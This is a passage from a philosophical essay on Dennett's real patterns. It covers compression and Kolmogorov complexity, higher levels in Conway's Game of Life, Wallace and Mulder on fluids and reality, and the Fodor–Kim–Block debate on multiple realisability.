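James McAllister, a philosopher of science, thinks this dependence on noise disqualifies the compression test. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026), he asks which patterns in data are evidence of structures in the world. He argues that one structure can leave the same pattern in two experiments, and that compression may detect it in one but not the other only because the noise differs. Dennett's frames D and F are an example, since the same routine for printing bars was used for both. But the dots in F are no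 evidence of that routine, so a test of what the data contain should treat the two frames differently. McAllister's objection is stronger for E, where there is plenty of evidence of the routine, but whether the test finds a pattern still depends on how many bits it takes to encode "stripes".

### Why a name is not a description

Dennett says in a footnote that a description has to belong to a completely general system, one that could handle any frame. This rules out replacing frame F with a much shorter message, the letter "F". A system that named all 2⁹⁰⁰ frames would need a different name for each, and the longest names would take 900 bits, as many as the bit map. The letter works for six frames only because the sender has already given the receiver all six pictures, so sending the letter doesn't compress anything.

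Steve Petersen, a philosopher who uses the compression test to say when several things make up a single object, found a way round this footnote in *Composition as pattern* (2018). He starts from a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and stores one chosen string inside it. If the input begins with 1, the altered machine prints the stored string. If the input begins with 0, it drops the 0 and runs the rest as an ordinary program. The chosen string now has a one-bit description, and the description of every other string is only one bit longer.

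This machine is as general as Dennett could require, because it can still print every frame. So his footnote does not exclude it, and with the right machine any frame contains a "real pattern". Petersen says Dennett either did not notice the problem or chose not to address it.

### The choice of programming language

A standard mathematical result limits the damage. Any universal machine can run programs written for any other if it first receives a program that imitates the other machine. If *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the complexities measured on two such machines, then for every string *S*

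|*K*₁(*S*) − *K*₂(*S*)| ≤ *c*,

where *c* is the length of the longer of the two imitating programs. The constant *c* depends on the machines and not on *S*. If it is 1,000 bits, it hardly matters for a string of a billion digits. For a 900-dot frame it can matter more than everything in the table.

The result does not rule out Petersen's altered machine. A program that imitates that machine has to contain the stored string, so *c* is at least about as large as the string's own complexity. Petersen proposes measuring complexity on a small machine. He cites the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, which recommends a machine whose number of internal states multiplied by its number of symbols is less than 30. The complete rules of such a machine fit into fewer than 200 bits, too few to store a random 900-dot picture.

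Suñé and Martínez accept that a small enough machine makes the bias negligible, and suggest that philosophers can think of a popular language such as Python. That seems right for large data sets. But it doesn't help much with E, because two small machines may still differ by more than 77 bits even if neither is rigged.

How much this matters for beliefs depends on how large the saving is in their case. Dennett points out that it's easy to predict from the intentional stance that someone will duck if you throw a brick at him. He thinks the same prediction will always be intractable for anyone who has to trace the photons from the brick to the eye and the chemical signals from nerve to nerve. If the saving is that large, no reasonable choice of language will cancel it. Petersen makes a similar point about tables and cats, which he takes to be so compressible that creatures with similar brains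 will agree about them. He compares the remaining relativity to that of velocity, which physicists consider no less legitimate for being measured relative to something, usually the Earth.

### Patterns that nobody has found

Dennett defines a pattern in data as real if there is a more efficient description of the data than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Two pages earlier, he writes that a pattern is "by definition" a candidate for pattern recognition, and that this gives patterns a "loose but unbreakable link to observers or perspectives". It is not obvious that this link is compatible with a definition that lets a pattern exist even if no one can describe it.

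Dennett's examples show how much finding a pattern depends on the finder. The bars stand out because human eyes are good at detecting edges. Suppose someone replaces each group of four dots in frame B with a single hexadecimal digit, using 0 to 9 and A to F for the sixteen possible groups. The data are the same, but Dennett thinks people would struggle to tell the result from a random series. He exaggerates a little. With black as 1 and white as 0, an all-black group becomes F and an all-white group becomes 0. Even after 10 per cent noise, these two make up more than half of the 225 digits, compared with one in eight in a random series. Anyone who counts the digits will see this difference, though they may miss it by eye.

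Seeing a pattern depends as much on knowledge as on eyesight. Expert chess players can glance at a position from a real game and reconstruct it from memory with high accuracy, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Novices find both boards equally hard. Dennett compares this to the way anyone who knows English remembers a sentence about a frightened cat more easily than the same letters out of order.

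One can describe the expert's advantage without making the pattern a matter of opinion. Suñé and Martínez define the conditional complexity *K*(*S*|*T*) as the length of the shortest program that outputs *S* given *T* as input. In their example, *S* is a recorded conversation and *T* is a library of statistics about speech. For chess, let *S* be the position and *T* everything the expert knows about how games go. The difference *K*(*S*) − *K*(*S*|*T*) measures how much that knowledge shortens the program. It is large for a position from a real game and close to zero for a random one. The novice lacks *T*, but that doesn't change the relation between *T* and the position.

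Observers can also be wrong about what is compressible. In Petersen's view, patterns may be relative to how a creature's brain computes, but not to what the creature thinks. Its senses may give it poor data, and even with perfect data it might need an impossibly long time to find a good compression.

No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, even given unlimited time. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) lists this first among several difficulties in applying the measure to nature. It follows from the halting problem, which is that some programs run for ever and no procedure can always tell which. Suppose that one of Nozick's Martians runs every program shorter than 900 bits side by side. If any of them prints the frame, she will eventually see it and know that the frame has a pattern. But while none has, she can't in general conclude that none ever will.

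This asymmetry largely removes the tension in what Dennett wrote. A patient enough searcher would find any real pattern, so every real pattern is a candidate for recognition even if nobody ever recognises it. But no searcher can always show that a pattern is absent. "Recognition" here means only that some program prints the data, and that program may be code that no human could follow or would care about. The definition therefore ties patterns to possible computation and hardly at all to human observers. Observers do affect which patterns are noticed and used. McAllister similarly holds that a pattern is an objective feature of the data but acquires significance only when an observer picks it out.

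Frame F probably has a real pattern by Dennett's own definition, and the bars are part of it, though no one could see it by looking. Dennett's noise came from a computer's "random number" generator, so it was not truly random. He explains in a footnote that such a generator is a short subroutine, and that anyone who has its description can produce exactly the same digits, but he does not apply this to F. Someone with the subroutine and its starting value could work out which dots the program had flipped, and then reproduce F exactly from the bar code and those flips. That description may well take fewer than 900 bits, and for a much taller frame it certainly would. The table's figure of 900 holds for truly random noise.

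### Exact copies and good-enough copies

So far, a description has had to reproduce every dot. Computer scientists call this lossless compression, and some common sound and picture formats use it. Mobile phone networks use lossy compression, which discards detail but keeps speech recognisable. Dennett's definition requires a description of the data that is more efficient than the bit map. He illustrates it with exact copies but soon allows inexact ones too.

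Dennett describes three attitudes to the noise in frame A. Someone who wants every detail will describe the frame as bar code with a list of exceptions. Someone else may care how much noise there is but not where it falls, and to them A and C show the same pattern, bar code with 25 per cent noise. A third person ignores the noise and just sees bar code. Copy editors go further and remove it. Dennett's example is a sentence full of misspellings that he wants his copy editor to leave alone, though he doesn't mind which misspellings the printer puts in.

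"Bar code with 25 per cent noise" is much shorter than 730 bits, but about 2⁷²⁵ different frames fit it, and it doesn't specify which of them is A. Its length therefore can't be fairly compared with that of the bit map, which specifies A exactly.

Judging inexact descriptions by length alone goes wrong with frame F. If a copy only has to have the right statistics, the instruction "toss a coin for each dot" is enough to describe F. This makes F's statistical description the shortest of the six frames, although its exact description is the longest. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a short note on Dennett's argument, observes that randomness becomes "eminently compressible" when only the statistics have to match.

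An inexact description therefore needs a test of accuracy as well as length. Shalizi and Crutchfield suggest that a scheme captures a pattern if it predicts the data better than one that treats every dot as independent of the rest. The bar code passes in E, where it gets about two dots in three right, and fails in F, where it does no better than chance. They credit Dennett as the first, as far as they know, to make error-tolerant predictors central to an account of patterns. They also think his account needs more mathematics. Dennett talks about noise in a single frame, but noise involves probabilities, which in their view apply to a whole collection of frames that the same process might have produced.

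Kolmogorov had already suggested a way to connect the two kinds of description for a single frame. Suñé and Martínez explain it as a two-part code. The first part specifies a set of frames of which this one is a typical member, and the second gives the frame's position in a numbered list of that set. For frame A, the set could be all frames that differ from clean bar code in exactly 225 dots. Specifying the set is the inexact description, and giving the position takes about 725 bits. Together they reproduce A exactly. The best two-part code is as short as the shortest program of any kind, give or take a constant. So one can still use exact compression to judge an inexact description, by checking whether it shortens the rest of the message by more than its own length. For a truly random F, no set gives a shorter code than the set of all 900-dot frames, and giving F's position in that set takes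 the full 900 bits.

Nobody has ever written the second part of such a message for a person. A prediction that the man will duck leaves out almost everything about his nerves and muscles, and no one who makes it could supply the missing detail. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse raises a related difficulty in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022). Dennett treats high-level models as compressed representations of a system's fine-grained behaviour, and Millhouse argues that the way data scientists work complicates this view and undermines the usual case for real patterns. In another paper, which the Santa Fe Institute has summarised, he argues that compressibility alone does not make a pattern real and that a stricter test is needed.

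A simpler way to apply the test to the man and the brick is to compress a coarser record that notes only when people throw things at him and whether he ducks. The claim that he ducks when he sees something coming would shorten that record a good deal. But someone has to choose the record first, just as the Martian had to choose between watching the brokerage's books and watching the air in the room. Dennett's definition applies to data that somebody has already written down as dots or digits, and it doesn't specify how to write them down.

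## If the lowest level fixes everything, what do higher levels add?

Dennett used the Game of Life as an intermediate case between his printed frames and human beings. The mathematician John Horton Conway devised the game, and Martin Gardner introduced it to a wide public in *Scientific American* in 1970. Its world consists only of dots, so nobody has to choose how to write the data down. Anyone can know everything about its lowest level, which makes it a good case for asking what a higher level could add.

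### A world with one law

Life runs on a grid of square cells, each of them ON or OFF, and time advances in steps. What a cell does next depends on how many of its eight neighbours are ON:

- If exactly two are, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are, the cell is ON at the next step, whatever it was before.
- Otherwise the cell is OFF at the next step.

That rule is the whole physics of Life. Four ON cells in a square never change. Three in a row alternate forever between a horizontal and a vertical line. A long diagonal line loses its two end cells at every step until nothing remains. Nothing is random or hidden, so anyone who takes the physical stance and applies the rule will predict every later state perfectly, just as Nozick's Martians could predict us.

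One pattern of five ON cells, the glider, does something more interesting:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

After four steps, the glider has its original shape again, one cell further right and one cell further down. The rule is the same at every place and time, so this repeats every four steps as long as the glider meets nothing. It therefore moves *n* cells diagonally in 4*n* steps.

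We can work out with one division that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 cells from where it started. Updating every cell on a 200 by 200 grid would instead take 16 million updates (40,000 cells, 400 times each). An OFF cell with no ON neighbours stays OFF, so we could update only the 25 cells in and around the glider, which would take 10,000 updates. With either method of updating, a longer forecast needs more updates, but it still needs only one division if we use the glider's speed.

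The shortcut works only if nothing is in the way, so a forecaster has to check the rest of the grid first. It might contain an eater, a small pattern that stays still when left alone. When a glider runs into an eater from the right direction, a bridge of cells forms between them and then dies of overcrowding, removing part of both patterns. Within four steps, the eater has repaired itself and the glider is gone. Dennett points out that, unlike the rule for cells, generalisations about gliders and eaters need a "usually", because stray debris can disrupt these patterns.

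The glider level also has a different kind of object. Cells stay where they are and switch on and off, so nothing moves at their level. At the glider level, a single glider travels across the grid, changing shape as it goes. Within twelve steps it has entirely left its original block of nine cells. Dennett asks whether this motion is real or only apparent. He also asks whether, if we say that only patterns move, those patterns are real.

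Steinhart, in *The Existence of Software*, proposes that a higher-level object exists where a process follows a rule that can be stated without mentioning the rule for cells. The glider meets this test because someone who had never heard of Conway's rule could draw every stage of a glider's movement from a list of its four shapes and the shift that goes with each. The r-pentomino, another pattern of five cells, fails because it grows into a spreading tangle, and one can find out what the tangle does next only by running the rule for cells.

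### From gliders to a chess player

Once people know how gliders and eaters behave, they can use them as parts. Streams of gliders can carry signals, and larger assemblies can read them. In principle, people could build a universal Turing machine this way, which could compute anything that any computer can. Dennett imagines one running a chess program that plays against itself, and describes four ways to predict what the grid will do.

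| Level | What there is | How one predicts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | ON and OFF cells | Apply the rule to every cell | Nothing |
| Gliders and eaters | Objects that move and collide | Use what is known about each object | Debris gets in the way |
| Turing machine | Symbols and machine states | Follow the program | Debris breaks the machine |
| Chess player | Positions and possible moves | Find the best move | Debris again, or the program plays badly |

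Dennett compares the observer to a codebreaker, who has to guess at an interpretation and see whether it works, because nobody would discover the chess game just by looking at the dots. An observer who has worked out which glider streams stand for which moves can predict that the next stream will be the one for "rook takes queen". Dennett calls the reduction in work "stupendous", since the observer thinks of White's best move instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

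He took the size from William Poundstone, who estimated in *The Recursive Universe* (1985) that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal Turing machine would need about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Anyone far enough away to see all of it would see only a hazy glow, like a galaxy.

Enthusiasts have since built machines on this scale. Paul Rendell made a working Turing machine, which Steinhart illustrates. Andrew Wade's 2010 pattern, described in LifeWiki's *Gemini*, moves by rebuilding itself further along. Its 846,278 ON cells are spread over a box of about 1.8 × 10¹³ cells, close to Poundstone's figure. Every 33,699,586 steps, it shifts 5,120 cells along one axis and 1,024 along the other. Updating every cell in the box through one such cycle would take about 6 × 10²⁰ updates, but someone who knows the pattern can find its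 new position by adding the two shifts to its coordinates.

Gemini never leaves more than one copy of itself. cp4space's *Fully self-directed replication* (2018) identifies Adam Goucher's "metacell" of that year as the first pattern in Life that could make unlimited copies of itself. A contributor known as Hippo.69 later finished a pattern that begins as a line one cell thick and builds a machine that rebuilds the line elsewhere. LifeWiki's *Unidimensional spaceship* dates its completion to 1 December 2025, after nine years of collaboration.

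Goucher's machine illustrates what a higher-level explanation does. In a film of it, one machine multiplies to thirteen, and then the machines destroy themselves until only a single copy in the middle is left. The rule they follow explains why that one remains. Each machine receives a number from each of its four neighbours and looks up the combination in a table of 4,096 entries. The entry determines whether it destroys itself at once or first builds copies in the empty spaces around it. A record of every cell would contain the same events, but each frame of the film would take an hour to compute, and a viewer could study the record for years without learning why the middle copy remained.

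### Derivable but not redundant

Gliders, machine states and chess moves all supervene on the cells, so two grids with identical cells cannot differ in, for example, who is winning the chess game. In one sense, then, the higher levels add nothing, because setting the cells is enough to produce the gliders.

Talk of gliders adds something even to a complete list of cells. A list for 400 steps records what one glider does in that time. The law that a glider moves *n* cells in 4*n* steps covers gliders at any place and for any length of time, and its derivation explains why the law holds, which is that the shape comes back after four steps. The law can be derived from the rule for cells in a few lines, but one still has to discover it, and it is no more redundant than Euclid's theorems, which all follow from his axioms.

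Supervenience also doesn't distinguish the higher-level descriptions worth having from the rest. The r-pentomino's tangle supervenes on the cells as strictly as the glider does, and Dennett's lost sock centre supervenes on the positions of his socks. Unlike either of these, the glider follows a short rule that can be applied without tracking individual cells.

An unlimited reasoner could drop the word "glider". She could say that whenever five cells in a certain arrangement are ON and the cells around them are OFF, the same arrangement appears one cell further along four steps later. That is the glider law with the name spelled out. Even for her, only the word is dispensable. Without the regularity she would be like the Martian who follows a single course of events and lacks the general explanation. (Whether the glider itself *causes* anything is a separate dispute, since the cells seem to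 do all the work.)

### How the Game of Life misleads

The philosopher of science James Ladyman thinks that philosophers have drawn some good lessons about patterns from Life and some bad ones. He points out in *Patterns All The Way Up* that Life has one privileged level, on which everything else depends. Physics currently has no such level. Its two most basic theories, the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity, are separate and incomplete, and nobody knows whether physics has a lowest level.

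This difference doesn't weaken Dennett's case. Life's bottom level is finite, exact and completely known. This is the best case for an opponent of higher levels, yet the description of gliders is still not redundant. Uncertainty about the bottom level can hardly make higher levels *more* dispensable. Goucher's metacells can also be programmed to imitate the cells of other grid worlds, including Life. An observer who saw only metacells imitating Life would take them for the bottom level and would find gliders that obey the same law.

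Ladyman's point about evidence is more serious. A glider shows up in only one kind of data, the states of the cells. Scientists usually accept a new object only when different kinds of evidence agree. Henri Poincaré accepted atoms after Jean Perrin counted them by unrelated methods and got matching results. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain rocks and fossils, and the theory gained acceptance after surveys of magnetism on the ocean floor. Temperature likewise shows up in many settings, unlike gliders and eaters.

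Much about people is hidden, whereas nothing in Life is, so nobody needs a second line of evidence there. Jay's wish to avoid Sally may show both in what he says and in where he goes. These agree in a sense, but both are behaviour, and we can't tell from Life whether evidence of another kind would also have to agree.

Ladyman also says that patterns in Life lose no information, whereas those in science nearly always do. If you know where a glider is and which of its four shapes it has, you can recover every cell. Nobody can recover the positions of 10²³ particles from the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Even Boyle's law, that pressure is inversely proportional to volume at a fixed temperature, is only approximately true, and only if the volume changes slowly. But Ladyman's claim about Life doesn't hold for the chess player, because you can't work out where each glider is from its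 board position, and it may not make the move one predicts.

### Is a fluid just its atoms, or a useful fiction?

Wallace's sealed box of 10²⁴ atoms is a real case in which the lower level is well understood. Physicists can derive the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids from the laws for the atoms, yet the two theories seem to disagree about what is in the box. The atomic theory describes separate particles moving through empty space, while the fluid theory describes a continuous substance. Because the derivation connects the theories, Wallace doesn't think we can simply treat each as true of its own subject.

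Wallace rejects the natural reply that a fluid is just all its atoms taken together. He objects that a collection of scattered points is not a continuum, and that the physics makes no use of the idea. In the clearest derivations he knows, the fluid corresponds to the part of the atoms' distribution that varies most gradually when the distribution is broken down into waves. The idea of parts and wholes fits even worse at lower levels. Wallace places the statement that a proton consists of three quarks somewhere between a forgivable simplification and "a story we tell children". Physicists identify quarks with disturbances in a field, and a disturbance is not made of its field in the way that a wall is made of bricks. He allows that a fluid is "sorta" made up of atoms, but would refer the reader to the mathematics for the details.

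If being higher-level were enough to make a fluid just a useful fiction about atoms, atoms would be fictions too, because they are higher-level objects relative to the quantum theory of nuclei and electrons. That theory rests on the quantum fields of the Standard Model, which physicists regard as an approximation to something they have not yet found. Most expect even space and time to depend on something deeper that is not in space or time. Protons and every other object in any theory that has passed a test would therefore be fictions, and so would people.

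A sceptic can accept all this and still say that only the bottom level is real, whatever it may be. This position is consistent, but it is no longer an objection to beliefs in particular. Dennett asked whether beliefs are as real as electrons, and on this view neither is real.

### Tigers and Dennett's criterion

Wallace's own answer is that the fluid is a pattern in the behaviour of the atoms. According to what he calls Dennett's criterion, large-scale objects are patterns, and whether a pattern is real depends on how useful the theories that include it are, especially on their "explanatory power and predictive reliability".

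Wallace (2011), in *Decoherence and Ontology*, illustrates the criterion with the tigers of Kanha National Park in India. Predicting their hunting from the motions of molecules would require solving about 10³⁵ equations at once. Wallace points out that the park itself is already a perfect simulation, running in real time. A computer that copied it down to the last electron would reveal no more than the park does, and would explain none of it. Biologists instead describe cells, and then deer, grass and camouflage. At each stage they accept a slightly higher risk of error to understand far more.

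Wallace also says that someone who could follow every atom but never spoke of temperature would be missing an objective property of the system. This corrects a common textbook remark that physicists speak of temperature only because they cannot follow every atom.

He goes too far, though, in saying that no algorithm could tell us which higher-level phenomena to look for. On a finite Life grid, the Martian's method of trying every grouping would eventually find them. The claim is true of any search that people could carry out, because they have to think of tigers, or of chess, before they can check whether the idea works.

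Wallace's most controversial use of the criterion concerns quantum mechanics, whose equations can lead to a state that combines, say, a sleeping cat with a waking one. He argues that both cats exist, in separate "worlds", because each part of the state contains patterns that behave like an ordinary world.

### What does the word "real" add?

Wallace sees that his own criterion leaves open what it means to call a pattern real. It cannot just mean that the pattern exists, because sorting patterns into real ones and mere ones already assumes that both kinds exist. It also cannot mean that calling the pattern real is useful, because a physicist who uses the fluid equations works in exactly the same way whether or not she believes in fluids. Philosophers could stipulate that a pattern exists if it passes some test, such as the one based on compression that Ladyman and Don Ross have proposed, but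 then it is unclear what could settle a disagreement between people who prefer different tests.

Wallace's solution is to start from the mathematics. A physical theory represents the world by equations, and a list of the objects in the world translates those equations into ordinary language and adds something they do not contain. For example, one can treat density as the basic property of a fluid and add it up over a region to get the mass, or treat mass as basic and define density from it. The equations are the same either way, and physicists choose whichever version is clearer for the job without asking which is true.

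On this account, the statement that there is a fluid in the box is supported by a mathematical result and a choice of helpful wording. The result is that some features of the atoms' behaviour approximately obey the fluid equations, which doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. The statement that there are atoms in the box is supported in the same two ways, so we have no more reason to call the atoms "real" than the fluid.

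Wallace extends this to people, "throwing caution to the wind", and concludes that they do have beliefs. But the first support is much weaker for beliefs, because nobody has derived folk psychology from the workings of the brain as physicists have derived the behaviour of fluids from atoms. Wallace accepts that we need to be able to understand the mechanisms that make the intentional stance succeed, and most of that work remains to be done. He also concedes that sciences outside physics depend too heavily on ordinary language for that language to be only an optional translation.

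### Useful to whom?

In *The Classical Stance* (2024), the philosopher Ruward Mulder thinks that the criterion depends on more assumptions than Wallace admits. He says it relies on two senses of "real". In the weak sense, every pattern in the lower-level facts is real, including the water of the Bosphorus taken together with your right toe, while in the strong sense only the useful patterns are. Wallace denies that it is "just a pragmatic matter" whether we take tigers seriously. Mulder replies that the equations don't require anyone to infer that a useful pattern is real in the strong sense, so that inference must depend on some further philosophical commitment.

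He makes the point mainly about quantum worlds. One can divide a quantum state into parts in many ways, and in some of these divisions the parts stop interfering with one another and behave like ordinary worlds. Mulder agrees that this is an objective fact about those divisions, but he doesn't agree that it makes their parts more real than the parts of any other division. He also objects that matching the equations of two theories doesn't explain how their concepts correspond. The gap between the concepts is wide when one theory describes cats in space and the other describes an abstract mathematical state. It is narrower for fluids, because the atoms and the fluid at least occupy the same region of space.

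One of Mulder's own examples suggests an answer to the worry about usefulness. He contrasts temperature, which depends on each particle's mass times the square of its speed, with a made-up quantity that uses the square of the mass and the cube of the speed. He says both are there in the gas, but the second is useless to us. This difference in usefulness lies partly in the gases themselves. If helium and argon stay in contact for long enough, they reach the same temperature, but the average value of the made-up quantity ends up about three times as large in argon because argon atoms are heavier. Temperature is useful because we can use it to predict when heat will stop flowing between two bodies, which doesn't depend on our interests.

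Mulder is therefore right that Wallace's wording puts too much emphasis on usefulness. A pattern's existence should not depend on its usefulness, although usefulness is often how people discover it. Dennett's 1991 definition avoids this problem because it does not mention usefulness.

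## How can one pattern be built from many different physical parts?

Gases made of different atoms can share a temperature, and a chess program can run on silicon chips or, in principle, on streams of gliders in the Game of Life. Some philosophers take this multiple realisability as the best evidence for higher-level kinds. Others think it makes those kinds too mixed for science, because it is hard to see why things with nothing physical in common would keep behaving alike.

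### Octopuses, shells and cheques

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), argued against the theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. Its defenders have to name a state that every creature in pain has and that no creature incapable of pain could have. Mammal, reptile and octopus brains must all be capable of being in that state. The theory also needs such a state for every other psychological condition. In a passage quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Putnam on identity theory*, he says the theory would be false if even one psychological condition clearly applied to both a mammal and an octopus but had a different physical correlate in each.

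Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, which means roughly that a state counts as pain because of what causes it and what it causes. He modeled the organism as a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Two such machines can have the same table of probabilities even if they are made of very different materials.

Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences, attacking the idea that they all reduce to physics. Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999) gives a simple example of this kind of reduction. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. A chemist can derive this rule by identifying baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the contents of the bubbles with carbon dioxide. Philosophers call such identifications bridge laws.

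Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, asked what bridge law would link the money in Gresham's law to physics. Gresham's law is that bad money drives out good: if two coins have the same face value but one contains better metal, people spend the worse one and keep the better. Fodor was willing to believe that every exchange of money is a physical event and obeys the laws of physics. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), others dollar bills, and others signing a cheque. A physical description of them all would be a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". Fodor's "immortal econophysicist" could compile the list at the end of the universe, but it would include only the exchanges that had happened, and a law must also cover those that could have happened.

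Fodor used "natural kind" to mean, roughly, a class that figures in laws. Events that move something to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower are not a natural kind, because no law applies to them for that reason. He thought that money is a natural kind in economics with no matching kind in physics, and that psychological kinds probably have no matching kinds in brain science. He held that the sciences other than physics exist "because of the way the world is put together", and that we would still need them if particles were large enough to see. If he is right, Nozick's Martians would need the natural kinds of economics too.

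Fodor did not deny that physics can explain each exchange. He thought reduction should aim to find the physical mechanisms by which events come to obey higher-level laws, and that these mechanisms might differ from case to case. *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) reports that many philosophers go further and suppose the argument refutes even the claim that physics can explain every single occurrence that other sciences explain. Sober disputes this stronger conclusion, and nothing in the wampum example supports it.

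If shells and cheques have nothing physical in common, it is odd that both obey Gresham's law, and the example doesn't explain why they do. Fodor himself later asked, "So then, why is there anything except physics?", a question that gave Loewer (2009) his title.

### Jade and pain

Fodor was replying to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who had used the argument's premise against it. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Kim accepts for the sake of argument that pain has many different realisers, and concludes from this that pain is not a scientific kind.

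His model is jade, which people once took for a single mineral but is actually two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. If millions of jade samples had turned out green, but the records showed that every one was jadeite, we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about the color of nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore not projectible in the ordinary way, meaning that we can't expect it to hold in new cases just because it held in the ones we examined.

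Ned Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates the point with a medical example. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis and failed none. They all also belong to the class of people with arthritis *or lupus*. If the success were projectible across that class, it would be evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even though none of the 50,000 has lupus.

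Kim allows some kinds to be defined with "or". Emeralds can be divided into African and non-African ones, and "all emeralds are green" is still a law, because the two groups are alike in the ways that matter. The problem arises only when the items are unlike, and Fodor insists that the realisers of pain are very unlike. If these are *N*ₕ in humans, *N*ᵣ in reptiles and *N*ₘ in Martians, then by law a creature is in pain exactly when it is in *N*ₕ or *N*ᵣ or *N*ₘ. Fodor says that this list is too mixed to appear in a law. Kim asks why pain should be able to appear in one, when it occurs in exactly the same cases.

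Take the generalisation that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety, and suppose that it is well confirmed for humans. It holds because of how human brains are wired. Martian brains have different wiring, so Kim sees no reason to expect it of Martians. Psychology would then split into a science of human pain, a science of reptilian pain and so on, each reducible to the biology of its own species. (Kim has a parallel argument from causal powers, which raises questions of its own.)

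Jay's friends could accept this, since they only want to predict a human being. It is harder for Dennett to accept, because his intentional systems also include mice, chess computers and, presumably, the alien tax lawyer Rudolfo. If Kim is right, a lifetime of successfully predicting human neighbours is no evidence that the same method will work on Rudolfo.

According to Block, Fodor replied in 1997 that pain differs from jade because only jadeite and nephrite could ever be jade, whereas the list of physical states that could realise pain is open-ended. Block thinks this makes matters worse for Fodor, and he seems right, because an open-ended list gives us even less reason to expect the next item to resemble the last.

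### Why unlike things behave alike

Fodor's own example suggests a better answer. Shells and banknotes are physically different, but the people who use either would rather be rich than poor, so they keep the better money and spend the worse. Whatever makes Gresham's law true therefore hardly varies with the kind of money, and someone who has seen the law at work with silver coins can reasonably expect it with paper.

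Dennett also explains shared patterns by looking for a common source. He saw a sort of regularity that philosophers had neglected, one "preserved under selection pressure", which lies between that of a planet obeying physics and that of a clerk following a rule book. Birds' wings respect the principles of aerodynamics, though no bird has them written down inside it. A good rule of thought may be similar. An animal that learns where a predator is but fails to stay away will leave fewer offspring, whatever its brain is made of. Natural selection therefore removes exceptions to the rule regardless of the material, and learning and deliberate design can do the same.

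This gives us a reason, which Kim's argument leaves out, to expect Martians to react to pain in certain ways. If a reaction helps any creature that has it, and Martians evolved, they probably have it too. But Block warns that such arguments are too easy to make. Being distracted by pain may help an animal by making it attend to its injury, but it would hinder somebody running from a bear on a sprained ankle. For most traits, we don't know whether selection favoured them or they are by-products of something else.

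Block therefore adds a second source of likeness. The laws of nature limit the ways of making something that does a given job. He calls this the Disney Principle because teacups think and talk in Walt Disney's films, whereas a real thinker needs more structure than a teacup has. An eye needs a material that lets light through without scrambling it, so even unrelated eyes will be alike in some respects, including some that selection never favoured. In Putnam's simpler example, a rigid round peg one inch across will not pass through a square hole with a one-inch diagonal, whether the peg is wood, metal or glass.

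Neither source makes all of a creature's properties carry over. Some US pilots in the Second World War felt old toothaches return as their sinuses expanded in unpressurised planes, in places where a dentist had once worked without local anaesthetic. Block would not expect this of a Martian, because it probably depends on how human nerves happen to run. He contrasts it with a result of the psychologist Roger Shepard. Someone who enjoys an unfamiliar fruit will probably reach for another like it, and the chance of treating a new item like the old one falls off roughly as

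e^(−*kd*),

where *d* is how different the two items seem and *k* sets how fast the chance falls. Shepard found curves of this shape in pigeons judging colours and in people judging Morse code. He also showed, from a few simple assumptions about the creature's needs and surroundings, that a good engineer would build in exactly this curve.

The engineering argument is better evidence here than the data. Pigeons and people are both vertebrates, so their matching curves might reflect machinery inherited from a common ancestor, but the argument would also apply to a Martian or an artificial mind. Block concludes that Fodor and Kim were both wrong to ask simply whether pain or perception is a kind, because the same class can support predictions about some properties but not others, and to varying degrees.

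### When two states can be merged

Fodor remarked that physically different events can count as one psychological kind if they share the properties that define the kind, such as their effects on behaviour. Probabilities make that condition exact. Suppose a brokerage checks each order once a minute and finds it waiting after a telephone call, waiting on a written slip, filled, or cancelled. While an order waits, the broker sometimes switches from one method to the other. After an order is filled or cancelled, a new one follows and is equally likely to be made by telephone or slip. Each row of the table gives invented probabilities for an order's state in the next minute, given its current state.

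| State now | Waiting, telephone | Waiting, slip | Filled | Cancelled | Waiting, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, telephone | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | **0.30** |
| Waiting, slip | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | **0.30** |
| Filled | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | **1.00** |
| Cancelled | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | **1.00** |

The first two rows differ because a telephone order is more likely than the other kind of waiting order to be a telephone order a minute later. Someone who cares only whether an order is waiting, filled or cancelled can ignore this difference. From either state, the chance is 0.30 that the order is still waiting a minute later, 0.60 that it is filled and 0.10 that it is cancelled. We can therefore merge the two states into one, "order waiting", without losing anything that person needs. The chance that a waiting order is eventually filled is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10),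 or about 86 per cent, however the broker placed it.

In general, let *P*(*i*, *j*) be the chance of moving from state *i* to state *j*. One can merge the states in each group without loss if, for any two states *i* and *i*′ in the same group and for every group *B*,

Σ *P*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *P*(*i*′, *j*), with each sum taken over the states *j* in *B*.

If a slip's chance of being filled in the next minute is 0.40 instead of 0.60, "order waiting" no longer has a single probability of leading to "filled". The slip's chance of remaining a waiting slip rises from 0.25 to 0.45, so that the row still adds up to 1. A clerk who had watched only telephone orders would be in the same position as a dealer who has seen only jadeite, and would wrongly expect 60 per cent of slips to be filled in the next minute.

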